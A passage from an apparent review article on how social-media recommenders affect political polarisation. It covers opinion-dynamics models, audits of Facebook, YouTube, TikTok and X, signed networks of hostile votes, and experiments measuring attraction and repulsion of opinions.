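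One population started with opinions in a bell curve around neutral, and the other started in two camps. With 21 available opinion positions and a strict recommender, the average squared opinion, a measure of extremism, rose by 69% in the neutral population and fell slightly in the two-camp population. Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more susceptible to polarisation, but this is partly because they start less extreme and have more room to move. The neutral population's measure rose from 0.14 to about 0.24, still below the 0.27 at which the two-camp population began.

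The range of available content had a larger effect, at least with a less strict recommender:

- With only the two extreme positions, as in the model by Rossi and colleagues, both populations became much more polarised, and users liked over 90% of what they saw.
- With a third, neutral position, the neutral content went viral and opinions gathered around it.
- With 11 or more positions, most users could find something close to their own view, and the distribution of opinions changed little.

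The extremism in the one-user model is therefore largely due to the lack of moderate content to recommend. The third result also describes only the distribution of opinions, so it could miss individual changes like those Lanzetti and colleagues found.

Davidson and Ye then used 11 positions and varied the weight of popularity in the score. When the weight was below one half, polarisation increased, mainly in the neutral population. Above one half, one position usually went viral across the whole population, and polarisation fell sharply.

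Viral content reduced polarisation because it was nearly always neutral or close to it, which follows from the model's assumptions. Likes depend on how close an item is to the user's opinion, and neutral content is at most 1 away from any user, while content at one extreme is 2 away from a user at the other. Users also never move away from content they dislike. If anger made content popular, a possibility the next section considers, an extreme item might go viral instead. Because the recommender counts likes across all users, different items can't go viral in different camps.

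### When a stronger message backfires

Viral content is in effect one message for everyone. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, examined what happens when a platform deliberately broadcasts one message to move a whole population towards an opinion of 1. The recommender in this model has a target and doesn't learn from clicks. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their contacts' opinions and the following term:

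u × exp(−s(u − x)²)

u is the position of the message, x is the person's opinion, and s is the person's sensitivity to disagreement. The exponential is 1 when u equals x and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Grünter and colleagues intend this as a more realistic version of bounded confidence, without the sharp cutoff.

Suppose s = 4 and everyone starts at 0.4. A message at 0.5 brings them all to 0.5, but a message at 0.9 takes them down to about 0.05. This second, much lower resting point appears once the message is stronger than 0.78. The message at 0.9 brings them to 0.9 only if they start above about 0.55.

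The backfire depends on a questionable feature of the formula. When someone rejects a message, the term is close to 0, which is also the neutral opinion, so the rejection pulls them towards neutrality. In the example, the term for someone at 0.4 is 0.33, so a message in favour of the policy makes them less favourable. In ordinary bounded-confidence models, a rejected message leaves the opinion unchanged. If the exponential instead set how far people move from their current opinion towards the message, the message at 0.9 would always bring them closer to it, though very slowly when they are far away.

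Grünter and colleagues also calculated the most effective personalised messages, which are always somewhat closer to 1 than the person's current opinion. For someone at 0.4, the best message is at 0.61. Repeatedly sending such messages brings everyone to 1 from any starting point. The platform has to know each person's opinion, and the method can fail if the platform overestimates how much disagreement people tolerate.

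### Two designs meant to reduce polarisation

Engineers have also used models of this kind to design recommenders that limit polarisation. They treat the population as a system to steer, repeatedly measuring its response and adjusting the recommendations.

The design by Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, relies on clicks while it is running. In the simulations, it repeats this cycle:

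1. It recommends the same position to a user for 60 steps and records how often they click.
2. A neural network, trained beforehand, estimates the user's opinion from the click rates.
3. The system estimates how changing one user's recommendations would affect everyone's eventual opinions, including through social contacts.
4. It adjusts each user's recommendations to get more clicks and lower a polarisation cost.

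The penalty is the sum, over all users, of the squared distance by which an opinion lies above 0.5 or below −0.5. A user at 0.8 adds 0.09, and a user at 0.4 adds nothing.

In simulations with 15 users, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared this design with a version that treated each user in isolation. With the network information, the value of the cost function was about 9.3% lower and engagement was about 1.3% higher. Eight users clicked more on extreme content, following the rule of Rossi and colleagues, and the other seven clicked most on content close to their own view. Reducing polarisation lost few clicks because the second group readily clicked on moderate content. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect a larger loss if people engage only with extreme content.

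Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, added content creators who shift towards their audience's opinions. Their recommender uses opinions directly rather than estimating them from clicks. It also accounts for the people who influence a user within d steps in the social network. Raising d leads to fewer clusters of creators, but it also moves content further from users' own opinions and leaves them less satisfied.

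The two designs target different outcomes. Schüepp and colleagues measure how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, however moderate the clusters are. Two tight clusters at −0.4 and 0.4 would score close to the maximum on that measure but incur no penalty in the design by Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

Both teams tested or developed their designs with versions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model in which influence always pulls opinions closer together. Moderate content therefore makes the user more moderate, and the user then has the same effect on their friends. The mathematical guarantees of Chandrasekaran and colleagues also require that a fixed set of recommendations always leads to the same final opinions, whatever opinions people start with. Bounded-confidence and reinforcement models generally don't meet this condition, because the same population can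 end up in one camp or two.

Suppose a user's current opinion, their initial leaning and their friends' opinions are all at 0.6, and the recommender shows the user content at −0.2. If the content has a weight of 0.2, attraction moves the user to 0.44. Under bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.5, the user stays at 0.6. Under the repulsion formula from the previous section, with a persuasiveness of 0.2 and a repulsion threshold of 0.5, the remedy makes the user more extreme, moving them to 0.70.

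## Do people and feeds select for agreement?

Many of the models above assume that people mainly encounter opinions close to their own, by choice or because a platform arranges it. Records from real platforms support a weaker version of that assumption. People also have substantial contact with opponents, and a feed that ranks by engagement can favour hostile posts over agreeable ones.

### Whom people reply to and follow

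Luan and colleagues looked for homophily in three datasets. The first covers 24 months of replies in a large politics forum on Reddit, and the second replies between Twitter users discussing vaccination in Italy in March 2021. In both, software estimated users' opinions from the text of their posts. The third records who followed whom among Twitter users who discussed one of six contentious US topics, such as abortion or gun control. Here a user's opinion is the average political leaning of the news sites they linked to.

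Luan and colleagues measured the range of opinions, from lowest to highest, among the people each user replied to or followed. For example, someone who replied to people at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 has a range of 0.3. They then gave every user the same number of contacts, drawn at random from the whole population. The real ranges were narrower than the random ones, by 0.63 standard deviations in the first month of Reddit data and 0.59 in the vaccination debate. This means a real range would be narrower than a random one roughly two times out of three.

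A narrow range means that a user's contacts resemble one another, but they needn't resemble the user. The average distance between users and their contacts was also smaller than in the random networks, but only by 0.23 and 0.22 standard deviations. The real contacts would be closer to the user than the random ones only about 56% of the time.

A stricter comparison moved each user's range to a random part of the opinion distribution without changing its width. The table shows how the real contacts compared.

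| Share of users | Reddit replies | Vaccination replies | Twitter follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average contact is closer than in the random set | 55–58% | Similar to Reddit | Generally over 60% |
| Most distant contact is closer than in the random set | 56–60% | Similar to Reddit | Generally over 70% |
| Own opinion lies within the contacts' range | 57–60% | Under 50% | Generally over 80% |

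The first two rows would be about 50% by chance. On Reddit, more than 40% of users were no closer in opinion to the people they replied to than to a random set with the same spread of opinions.

The pattern is clearly stronger for follows, which Luan and colleagues attribute partly to the strength of the tie. But the follow data cover topics on which users were already split into two camps, and they measure opinion differently. Users also had more contacts in the follow data, about 20 each for one presidential debate compared with fewer than two in the vaccination data. An average over 20 people is less noisy than one over two, so the same preference for similar people would produce higher percentages. The ranges weren't narrower for follows. The median range was about a third of the scale on Reddit, a fifth in the vaccination debate, and between 0.29 and 0.56 across the six Twitter topics.

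These data also fit poorly with the smooth exposure rules that many modellers use, in which the chance of contact falls steadily as the difference of opinion grows. The number of contacts tended to fall in this way for between 75% and 87% of users, but it fell at every step for only 3% of users on Reddit, 5% in the vaccination debate and 9% in the follow data. Requiring a fall at every step is a demanding test, and the result depends on how one divides the opinion scale. Still, some users had many contacts whose opinions were far from their own, possibly because they were arguing with them.

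These ranges tilt towards the local mainstream partly because of where people sit on the opinion scale. Someone at 0.05 has almost nobody on one side, so their range would be lopsided even if they picked contacts at random. In the reply data, the random networks reproduced much of the pattern, but not all of it. Far-right Reddit users replied to moderates even more than the random networks predicted, while some groups in the vaccination debate were less lopsided than predicted. In the follow data, the ranges were fairly symmetric.

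Like other network data, these data can't separate users' choices from the platform's. Luan and colleagues therefore call the ranges "effective", meaning that they reflect users' preferences, the opinions available to them and any filtering by the feed. They think it plausible that recommenders amplify existing preferences instead of creating new barriers, but they can't test this with their data. A wide range doesn't necessarily indicate tolerance, because hostile replies count the same as friendly ones.

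### What ranking adds to people's own choices

Researchers need to know both what users could have seen and what they saw to separate selection by people from selection by feeds. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used such data for 10.1 million users over six months. It tracked political news through three stages: what a user's friends shared, what the ranking algorithm put in the feed, and what the user clicked on. Each stage removed some content from the other side, but friend networks and clicks removed more than ranking did. Critics of the personalisation-polarisation hypothesis have relied on this result ever since.

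In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election. Segregation here means how much the news differs between liberals and conservatives. It was already high in the news that users could have seen, higher in what they actually saw, and highest in what they engaged with. The researchers also found an asymmetry, with a substantial part of the news reaching an exclusively conservative audience.

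The rise between the first two stages looks like an effect of the algorithm, and they interpreted it that way. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, argues instead that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall in that period. Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers behind the 2015 study, makes the case at greater length in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*.

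Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure audiences by website or by article. Suppose a newspaper publishes one article that only liberals read and another that only conservatives read. Counting by website would show a perfectly mixed audience, even though the two articles' audiences are completely segregated. Messing argues that much of the earlier research made news audiences look less divided than they are because it counted by website.

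The choice of baseline matters too. Messing points to an experiment by Guess and colleagues in which Facebook's ranked feed contained less political content from like-minded sources than a feed with the newest posts first. (A later section covers the experiment's findings on attitudes.) This can be consistent with a rise in segregation between the first two stages. Suppose a user's friends share 100 political stories, 30 of them from the other side, and the user has time to see 20. If the ranked feed includes five from the other side, that side's share falls from 30% to 25%. But if the newest 20 stories would have included only four, the ranked feed still shows the user more from the other side than a newest-first feed would.

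The users' own contribution is easier to identify. They choose what to engage with from what they see, and segregation rose again at that step.

### Simulated users on YouTube and TikTok

Researchers outside the companies seldom have records of everything a user might have seen, so many create automated accounts (bots) and record what the platform recommends. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found that most of the audits it covered took little account of personalisation. Researchers often started from a chosen video and followed recommendations at random. This can show which videos the system connects, but not what it would recommend to a person with a particular history.

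In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Watts and colleagues had bots reproduce the viewing of real users and compared them with "counterfactual" bots, which chose among the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two indicates how much of a person's partisan viewing comes from their own choices.

On average, relying only on the recommender led to less partisan viewing than the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. In another test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, however long the partisan history was, while the homepage adjusted more slowly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects users' preferences,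 at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender doesn't generally lead people to more partisan videos than they would pick themselves. But the comparison is with people who already use YouTube, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their preferences. The design can't detect that part of the feedback loop.

Other audits have tested whether a recommender favours one party. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 accounts, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) found the opposite skew, with more Republican than Democratic content in the bots' feeds. To check whether Republican videos were simply more popular, the researchers predicted what the bots would have seen if recommendations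 had depended only on measures such as plays, likes, shares and followers, and compared this with the actual skew.

A feed can have a partisan skew without selecting for agreement. Suppose it shows all users 60% Republican and 40% Democratic videos, whatever their views. Republicans then agree with 60% of what they see and Democrats with 40%. If the two parties have equal numbers of users, the average is 50%, the same as with an even mix.

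### Posts that attack the other side

The studies above classify content by its political leaning, so a calm post and an angry one from the same side count equally. A recommender trained on engagement may rank them very differently. In the example near the start, a post that provoked an angry reply outranked one close to the user's opinion.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found an early sign that this might happen in practice. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, they reported that posts about political opponents got more shares on both Facebook and Twitter. The finding is a correlation from the years before the 2020 US election. They couldn't see who shared the posts or how much the platforms' algorithms had increased the posts' audience.

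The predictors of engagement can change after major political events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) examined posts by partisan accounts in 2024. Hostility to the other party was ordinarily the strongest predictor of engagement for both Republicans and Democrats. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on July 13 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race on July 21, solidarity with one's own party became significantly more predictive. A recommender that keeps retraining on engagement could therefore favour different political posts from one month to the next.

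In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of ranking itself. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It copied the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline and covered the page before the user could read them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets in random order. For political tweets, users judged how partisan each was and whether its author expressed hostility to a political out-group, meaning people on the other side.

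| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to an out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

As an illustration, if 10% of the newest tweets had been hostile, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations would raise that share to about 17%. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4, rather than users, judge the tweets.

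Hostile tweets could come from either side. A Democrat might see a Republican attacking Democrats, or another Democrat attacking Republicans. A model with one opinion per person would treat the first tweet as contact with an opponent and the second as contact with an ally, even though both are hostile.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated by how much the user wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came mainly from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection. The users thus wanted more agreement than the engagement ranking gave them. However, Twitter's algorithm had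 already picked about half of the pool, and users might have welcomed polite posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

The audit covers a single moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influences the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. Twitter ranks tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow too, so the comparison reflects both which tweets are available and how the algorithm orders them.

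Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. They labelled the basic human values expressed in each post, compared them with the values users said they held, and checked which posts the ranked feed amplified. They attribute the mismatch between feeds and stated values to what people engage with. This fits the gap that Milli and colleagues found for political tweets.

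### How much contact is hostile?

Researchers often can't see hostility because most platforms record approval, such as likes and retweets. Two people with no recorded link might be enemies or might never have noticed each other. *Why it is important to consider negative ties when studying polarized debates* (2021) makes this point in a study of Dutch arguments over the Black Pete tradition. The researchers used software to judge from the text whether each mention of another user was friendly. Vaccario and colleagues note that many signed networks from online platforms depend on indirect methods like this.

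A few platforms record disapproval directly. *A Decade of News Forum Interactions* (Fraxanet, Gómez and colleagues, 2025) collects over 412 million votes on readers' comments at the Austrian newspaper *DerStandard*. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (Candellone, Babul and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from Menéame, a Spanish site where people post and discuss news stories. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studies Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

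| Setting | Negative response | Share negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menéame, general politics, 2022–2023 | Downvote on a story | 8% |
| Menéame, war in Ukraine, 2022–2023 | Downvote on a story | 17% |
| *DerStandard*, all topics, 2013–2022 | Downvote on a comment | 23% |
| Community Notes, July 2021 to February 2022 | Unfavourable rating of a note | 32% |
| Community Notes, March to September 2022 | Unfavourable rating of a note | 39% |

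These shares count only recorded reactions, and someone may read ten comments they dislike but downvote only one. The settings also encourage different amounts of criticism. Community Notes contributors volunteer to judge other people's work, whereas Menéame's guidelines reserve downvotes for spam and rule-breaking, although users mostly use them to express disapproval. Negative reactions are too common on these sites to treat all contact as friendly, but the figures don't give a general rate of hostility online.

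Menéame has no personalised recommender, and its main page is the same for everyone. Candellone and colleagues still found two ideological factions among its users, more sharply divided over the war in Ukraine than over politics in general. Users' own choices can therefore produce such a division without personalisation, though this doesn't show how much a personalised feed would add. Identifying the most extreme users also required downvotes. In discussions of the war, these users upvoted stories from the Russian state-controlled outlet RT, but upvotes alone didn't distinguish them from other left-wing users.

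### Do hostile votes follow party lines?

Real signed networks are unlikely to be perfectly balanced, so in *Unpacking polarization*, Fraxanet, Pellert and colleagues (2024) looked for the division into camps with the fewest exceptions. An exception is a hostile link inside a camp or a friendly link between camps. They then shuffled the signs at random and counted the exceptions again. If the real network has 20 exceptions and the shuffled networks average 50, its alignment is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. An alignment of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 means perfect balance.

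They applied this to *DerStandard* and to Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. Both populations divided best into two camps. On Birdwatch, alignment varied around 0.65 in the first half of 2021, and the camps resembled the US parties. The larger camp was especially likely to label tweets by Republican-leaning authors as misleading, while the smaller tended to defend such tweets. Alignment was lower, at 0.40, among about 14,800 regular *DerStandard* users over eight years. On both sites, hostility between the camps contributed more to alignment than friendliness within them did.

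In *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024), the two main clusters in a network of 100 US senators also mostly match the parties. The network has 1,164 friendly and 835 hostile links, but their signs come from co-sponsorship of bills, as in the Senate network described earlier. Two senators can have a hostile link without any hostile contact, so the 42% share of hostile links isn't comparable with the shares in the table.

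Across topics on *DerStandard*, the share of negative votes had almost exactly zero correlation with alignment, which is how closely votes followed the main division. Discussions of national elections scored high on both. Refugees and COVID-19 policy provoked many negative votes, but these followed the division less closely, and both issues had produced unusual alliances in Austrian politics. Votes on corruption allegations followed the division closely, but relatively few were negative. Someone's opponent on vaccination may therefore be an ally on another issue, which a model with one fixed sign per pair of people can't represent.

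Hostility can also be common within groups. *Mesoscale structures in signed networks* (2025) examined 24 real networks, including social, political, financial and biological ones. In many of the social and political networks, both friendly and hostile links were concentrated inside groups, even when most triangles were balanced. Fraxanet and colleagues' method looks only for mutually hostile camps, so it would treat hostile links inside a group as exceptions to the structure.

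A platform's rules may affect how closely hostility follows the camps. Until February 2022, Community Notes displayed a note if a large enough majority of raters approved. X then introduced a "bridging" algorithm, which gives more weight to approval from people who have usually disagreed with each other. Bertani and colleagues found that ratings became more negative but less partisan after the change. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, while alignment fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The same pattern appeared among contributors who were active before the change, so newcomers can't fully explain it. Other changes on the platform still might, since there was no control group.

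One possible reason for the extra negativity is that new contributors needed a record of ratings that matched the eventual consensus before they could write notes, and rejecting a note with an obvious flaw takes less work than checking the sources of a good one.

The new algorithm didn't remove partisan rating. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) compared ratings from before and after X displayed a note. Once a note was visible, support for it rose among raters whose past ratings resembled the writer's and fell among those whose ratings had differed. The split was widest for notes that X later stopped displaying, and it was especially wide for notes on political posts.

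## How do opinions respond to what people are shown?

In the models, hiding opponents' posts can increase or reduce polarisation, depending on the influence rule. Researchers can test such rules by showing people an opinion and measuring how far they move towards it or away from it. An influence-response function describes how this movement depends on the initial disagreement. *Polarization on Social Media* uses one that covers several rules at once:

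shift = α(1 − γd) × (source's opinion − own opinion)

This is the formula from the filter-bubble simulation described earlier, with α for the persuasiveness of the message and 1/γ for the repulsion threshold. Influence weakens faster with the distance d when γ is higher. If γ is 0, people move a fixed share of the way towards any source, as in DeGroot's averaging. If γ is between 0 and 1, influence weakens with distance but never reverses. If γ is above 1, the repulsion threshold falls within the scale.

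The table shows what four rules predict when α is 0.2. Positive numbers are shifts towards the source.

| Rule | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging (γ = 0) | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Weakening attraction (γ = 0.8) | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Bounded confidence (threshold 0.3) | +0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Repulsion at a distance (γ = 2) | +0.02 | 0 | −0.14 |

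The predictions are similar for mild disagreement, so a test needs people who disagree strongly with the source. Their responses are also the hardest to measure, because someone at 0.05 who moves away from a source at 0.95 can move only another 0.05 before reaching the end of the scale.

The formula can't represent reinforcement, because it predicts no movement when two people already agree. It also leaves out whether people like the source, which is what matters in signed networks.

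### Laboratory experiments

Some early experiments that seemed to find repulsion showed participants the views of a rival group together with those of more extreme members of their own group. Participants moved away from the rivals, but this may have been only because they were moving towards their own side. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, avoided this problem by showing each participant one anonymous person's opinion at a time.

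In one experiment, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw another person's opinion on one issue and gave their own again. Each student did this seven to nine times with different issues and people, which produced 617 exchanges. According to the fitted curve, a student 50 points from the other person's opinion moved about 10 points towards it, and a student 90 points away moved about 19. There was no clear sign that influence weakened with distance or that it pushed opinions further apart.

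Students who agreed with the source moved about 4 points away on average. Takács and colleagues read this as a slight wish to differ, but any change from exact agreement is a move away, so inconsistent answers alone would produce the same result. Inconsistency could also make students who are far from the source seem more attracted to it than they are. A student who would normally answer 85 but answers 95 will probably give a lower number next time, and most sources lie in that direction.

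The second experiment tested whether dislike causes repulsion. In some of the 850 exchanges among 100 students, the researchers first tried to make participants dislike their partner, for example by telling them that the partner had cheated them in a game or had chosen to send them an insulting message. After seeing the disliked partner's opinion, 33% moved towards it, 58% didn't move and 9% moved away. Without the attempt to create dislike, the figures were 35%, 58% and 7%.

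However, the manipulation was weak, lowering the average rating of the partner only from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still on the friendly side of neutral. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about partisans who detest each other. The issues may also have mattered too little to the students. *Polarization on Social Media* notes that studies have found repulsion fairly consistently on strongly partisan topics, but not on more trivial ones.

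The distance between two people's opinions may not be the best predictor of influence. In some of the experiments that Starnini and colleagues review, the difference in the two people's confidence, not in their opinions, determined whether one compromised with the other or adopted the other's answer. This is a difficulty for bounded-confidence models, in which "confidence" refers only to a distance between opinions.

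### A month on Twitter and two on Facebook

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) used real political messages over a longer period. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media outlets and other organisations on the opposing side.

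On a seven-point scale of policy views, Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't. Democrats ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

Bail and colleagues also report larger effects for Republicans who paid more attention, rising from 0.19 points for those who followed the account all month to 0.60 for the 53 who correctly answered every weekly question about its posts. This increase isn't separate evidence that closer reading had a stronger effect, because the method attributes the entire average difference between the two randomly chosen groups to the people who complied. A stricter definition of compliance counts fewer people, so it automatically gives a larger effect per person.

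A repulsion model would predict the shift among Republicans, but there are other possible explanations. Participants saw more political content overall, which could itself have caused the shift, and the experiment had no comparison group that followed an account from their own side. The messages also came from prominent people and organisations, so Republicans may have been reacting against an elite rather than against distant opinions. We also do not know whether users would have read the messages without being paid. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (2022) found few such "boomerang effects", even with extremely partisan news.

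Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, seems to have found the opposite. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, Levy invited a random third of them to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets and another third to subscribe to up to four conservative ones. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet, without being paid to, and Facebook's algorithm selected which of the outlets' posts they saw. About two months later, 17,635 participants took a final survey.

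People invited to subscribe to outlets from the other side ended up slightly less hostile to the opposing party than people invited to subscribe to outlets from their own side. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations among everyone invited, and 0.06 among those who subscribed because of the invitation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 0.58 points smaller. The comparison with people who received no invitation is less reliable, because that group was more likely to take the final survey.

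The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Bail and colleagues' experiment, members of one of the two parties shifted their policy views slightly away from their opponents'. Levy found an effect on affective polarisation, but the effect on political opinions was small, precisely estimated and indistinguishable from zero. Levy also used news outlets as sources rather than opinion leaders (*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, 2022).

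Neither experiment supports simple averaging of political opinions. In Levy's experiment, the two invited groups visited news sites whose slant differed by 14% of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives. If people averaged their opinions with what they read, the groups' opinions should have moved apart, but any such movement was too small to detect.

### Estimating the response to a single post

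*Polarization on Social Media* reports two experiments by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache that estimate α and γ directly. They used advertisements to recruit Dutch Facebook users interested in politics, hoping to find people with strong opinions. In the first study, 199 people gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals. They then read a Facebook post of 100 to 200 words on each topic, said what position they thought each post took, and gave their opinions again. The analysis used the 311 responses left after exclusions for inattention and similar problems.

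In the second study, 272 people read short posts that participants in the first had written. About a third received no post on one of the two topics, which gave a baseline for how much answers changed without any influence.

The researchers estimated α and the product αγ. Dividing α by αγ gives the distance at which repulsion starts. The table shows their main estimates, with standard deviations in brackets to indicate uncertainty.

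| Measurement | α | αγ | Repulsion beyond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study, straight after reading | 0.209 (0.103) | 0.259 (0.152) | 0.81 |
| First study, a week later | 0.482 (0.221) | 0.663 (0.321) | 0.73 |
| Second study | 0.176 (0.136) | 0.356 (0.212) | 0.49 |

The article's text gives 0.221 and 0.276 for the first row, slightly different from the values in its table, but the threshold is still about 80% of the scale.

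With the values in the first row, attraction is strongest at a distance of 0.4. Someone whose opinion is at 0.3 and who reads a post at 0.7 moves to 0.34. Someone at 0.05 who reads a post at 0.95 moves away, to 0.03. Most disagreements therefore bring people slightly closer, and only people near opposite ends of the scale push each other apart.

These estimates are very uncertain. If αγ were one standard deviation lower and α stayed the same, there would be no repulsion anywhere on the scale. If α were one standard deviation lower instead, repulsion would start at 0.41. The researchers concluded that there was enough evidence that people move towards a post and that distance weakens this effect, but only weak evidence of repulsion. Even the weakening with distance is doubtful, because a simpler model, in which people move the same share of the way at any distance, fitted the first study's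 immediate responses just as well.

The wording of the posts mattered more. Some versions used words about harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and others used words about loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. In the model that included wording, people at either end of the political spectrum always moved towards a post with words that suited them, and those furthest to the right always moved away from a post with left-leaning words, even if they had nearly agreed with its position. A function based only on the distance between a person's opinion and the post's position can't capture this. But the effect of wording had largely disappeared a week later.

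The effect of the posts themselves hadn't disappeared by then, and may have grown. But only 62 people answered the follow-up survey, and the first study had no comparison group, so the result could reflect chance or other news that week.

The second study casts doubt on the first. People changed their answers no more after reading a post than without reading one, and the researchers concluded that the posts had little or no immediate effect. The posts were shorter and came from ordinary people, so they may have been less persuasive, but they were closer to what users see in a feed.

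### From one response to a whole population

The researchers then put the first study's immediate estimates into their simulation of filter bubbles. Over 10,000 runs, larger bubbles reduced polarisation on all three of their measures. People occasionally met someone whose opinion was distant enough to repel them, but attraction in the other encounters outweighed this. The simulation therefore supports the popular view that showing people a wider range of opinions reduces polarisation. The uncalibrated version had supported that view only for tolerant populations.

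A short calculation shows how much this depends on the threshold. An encounter at distance d narrows the spread of opinions roughly in proportion to d²(1 − γd), and widens it if this expression is negative. When opinions are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and anyone can meet anyone, the average of d² is 1/6 and the average of d³ is 1/10. The spread therefore shrinks at first if 1/6 is greater than γ/10, which means that the repulsion threshold, 1/γ, is above 0.6.

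The first study's threshold of about 0.8 is above this limit, but the second study's is below it. If the second study's estimates are right, unrestricted contact would initially push people apart. They are too uncertain to support that conclusion, but they show that the simulation's result depends on the first study.

The simulation also understates the uncertainty in its result. It draws new values of α and αγ for every encounter, so unusually high and low values cancel out within each run. But the uncertainty is about the average response, which would stay the same throughout a run. If the two values were instead drawn once for each population, still independently of each other, opinions would initially spread out in roughly a third of populations under unrestricted contact. The share would be smaller if the two estimates are positively correlated, as they probably are.

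The researchers acknowledge that the starting opinions also matter. Under the first study's estimates, two camps at 0.15 and 0.85 are close enough to attract each other, so more contact would bring them together. Camps at 0.05 and 0.95 repel each other, and more contact would keep them apart. The researchers add that people with extreme views tend to speak up more often, whereas everyone in the simulation is equally likely to be heard.

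### Opinion changes in platform data

Platform records cover far more people than experiments, but researchers have to infer both opinions and influence from them. Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022), in *Change my Mind*, estimated a confidence threshold for each user of the Reddit politics forum r/politics between May 2018 and December 2019. Software scored each post from 0 (anti-Trump) to 1 (pro-Trump), and a user's opinion was their average score for the month. The researchers then did the following for each user:

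1. They sorted the people the user had replied to that month, from the closest in opinion to the most distant.
2. They averaged the user's opinion with the first person's, then averaged the result with the second person's, and so on.
3. They found the point in this sequence that came closest to the user's actual opinion the next month.
4. They took the distance between the user's original opinion and the last person included as the user's threshold.

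Most thresholds were below 0.2, and users replied to people of all leanings almost regardless of their own leaning. These results fit the idea that people meet opponents without being open to their influence.

But the method assumes that users follow a bounded-confidence rule, and it can't show that they do. Suppose a user with an opinion of 0.3 replies to people at 0.35 and 0.8, and is at 0.25 the next month. The user has moved away from both, but the method picks the first person as the best match and records a threshold of 0.05. It does much the same for a user whose opinion doesn't change. A low threshold may therefore mean that nobody influenced the user.

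The opinion scores are also noisy. From one month to the next, 30% to 40% of users moved between the Democratic, neutral and Republican categories, far more than are likely to have changed their minds. Luan and colleagues (see the previous section) avoid this problem because they don't study opinion change.

In *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, Kozitsin (2021) compared several influence rules using data on 1.66 million users of VKontakte, a Russian network similar to Facebook. He estimated their support for President Putin from the accounts they followed in February, July and December 2018. Fewer than one in ten users moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 between February and July, or between July and December. About 60% of these shifts in the first period, and 58% in the second, were towards the average opinion of the user's friends.

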